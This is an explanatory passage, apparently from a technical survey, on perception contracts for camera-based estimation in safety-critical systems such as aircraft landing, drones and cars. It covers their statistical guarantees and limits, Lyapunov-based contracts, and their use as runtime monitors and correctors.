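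All 30 landings nevertheless stayed on a safe approach. A contract describes errors that are certainly tolerable, so an estimate that breaks it may still do no harm, or later estimates may correct it. But 30 successes are weak evidence for a safety-critical system, because at 95 per cent confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

The statistical bound is also less secure than it looks, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but Li and colleagues fitted the contract to the same samples. The further landings test the contract on new data, and conformance is higher there, at 98.6 per cent, but consecutive images from one landing are not independent. Li and colleagues also point out that the guarantee assumes the same mix of conditions in use as in the samples.

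The method was good at finding dangerous conditions. In eight of ten simulated landings under the lighting conditions that the algorithm removed, the aircraft left the safe approach. Some of these conditions had nearly ideal brightness, but glare from the sun hid the runway markings. In a second study, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates in varying fog and light. The drone succeeded in all 20 test flights under the conditions that the algorithm kept and failed in 19 of 20 under those that the algorithm removed, although the contract's measured conformance was only 72.4 per cent.

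### Using contracts during operation

Astorga and colleagues also propose using contracts as monitors. A contract that covers both low and high speeds may reject a bad estimate that does no harm to a slow car, because the same estimate would be dangerous at a higher speed. The monitor needs the car's true position, so it works only in simulators or on test sites with extra sensors.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends perception contracts with a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far a system is from its desired state and has to decrease over time. The resulting contract can show that an aircraft converges on its planned path, not only that it stays within a safe area. Li, Ji and colleagues use it to find the range of conditions in which a landing system remains stable, with images from simulations and Google Earth.

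*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts in reverse to correct estimates while the system is running. Suppose the contract limits the error to 0.2 metres and the camera-based estimate places the car 0.5 metres from the line. The true distance is then between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. A risk-based rule selects which distance in this range the controller should act on, and near the edge of a road it might select 0.7 metres. If the estimate violates the contract, the true distance may lie outside the range, and the controller cannot detect this.
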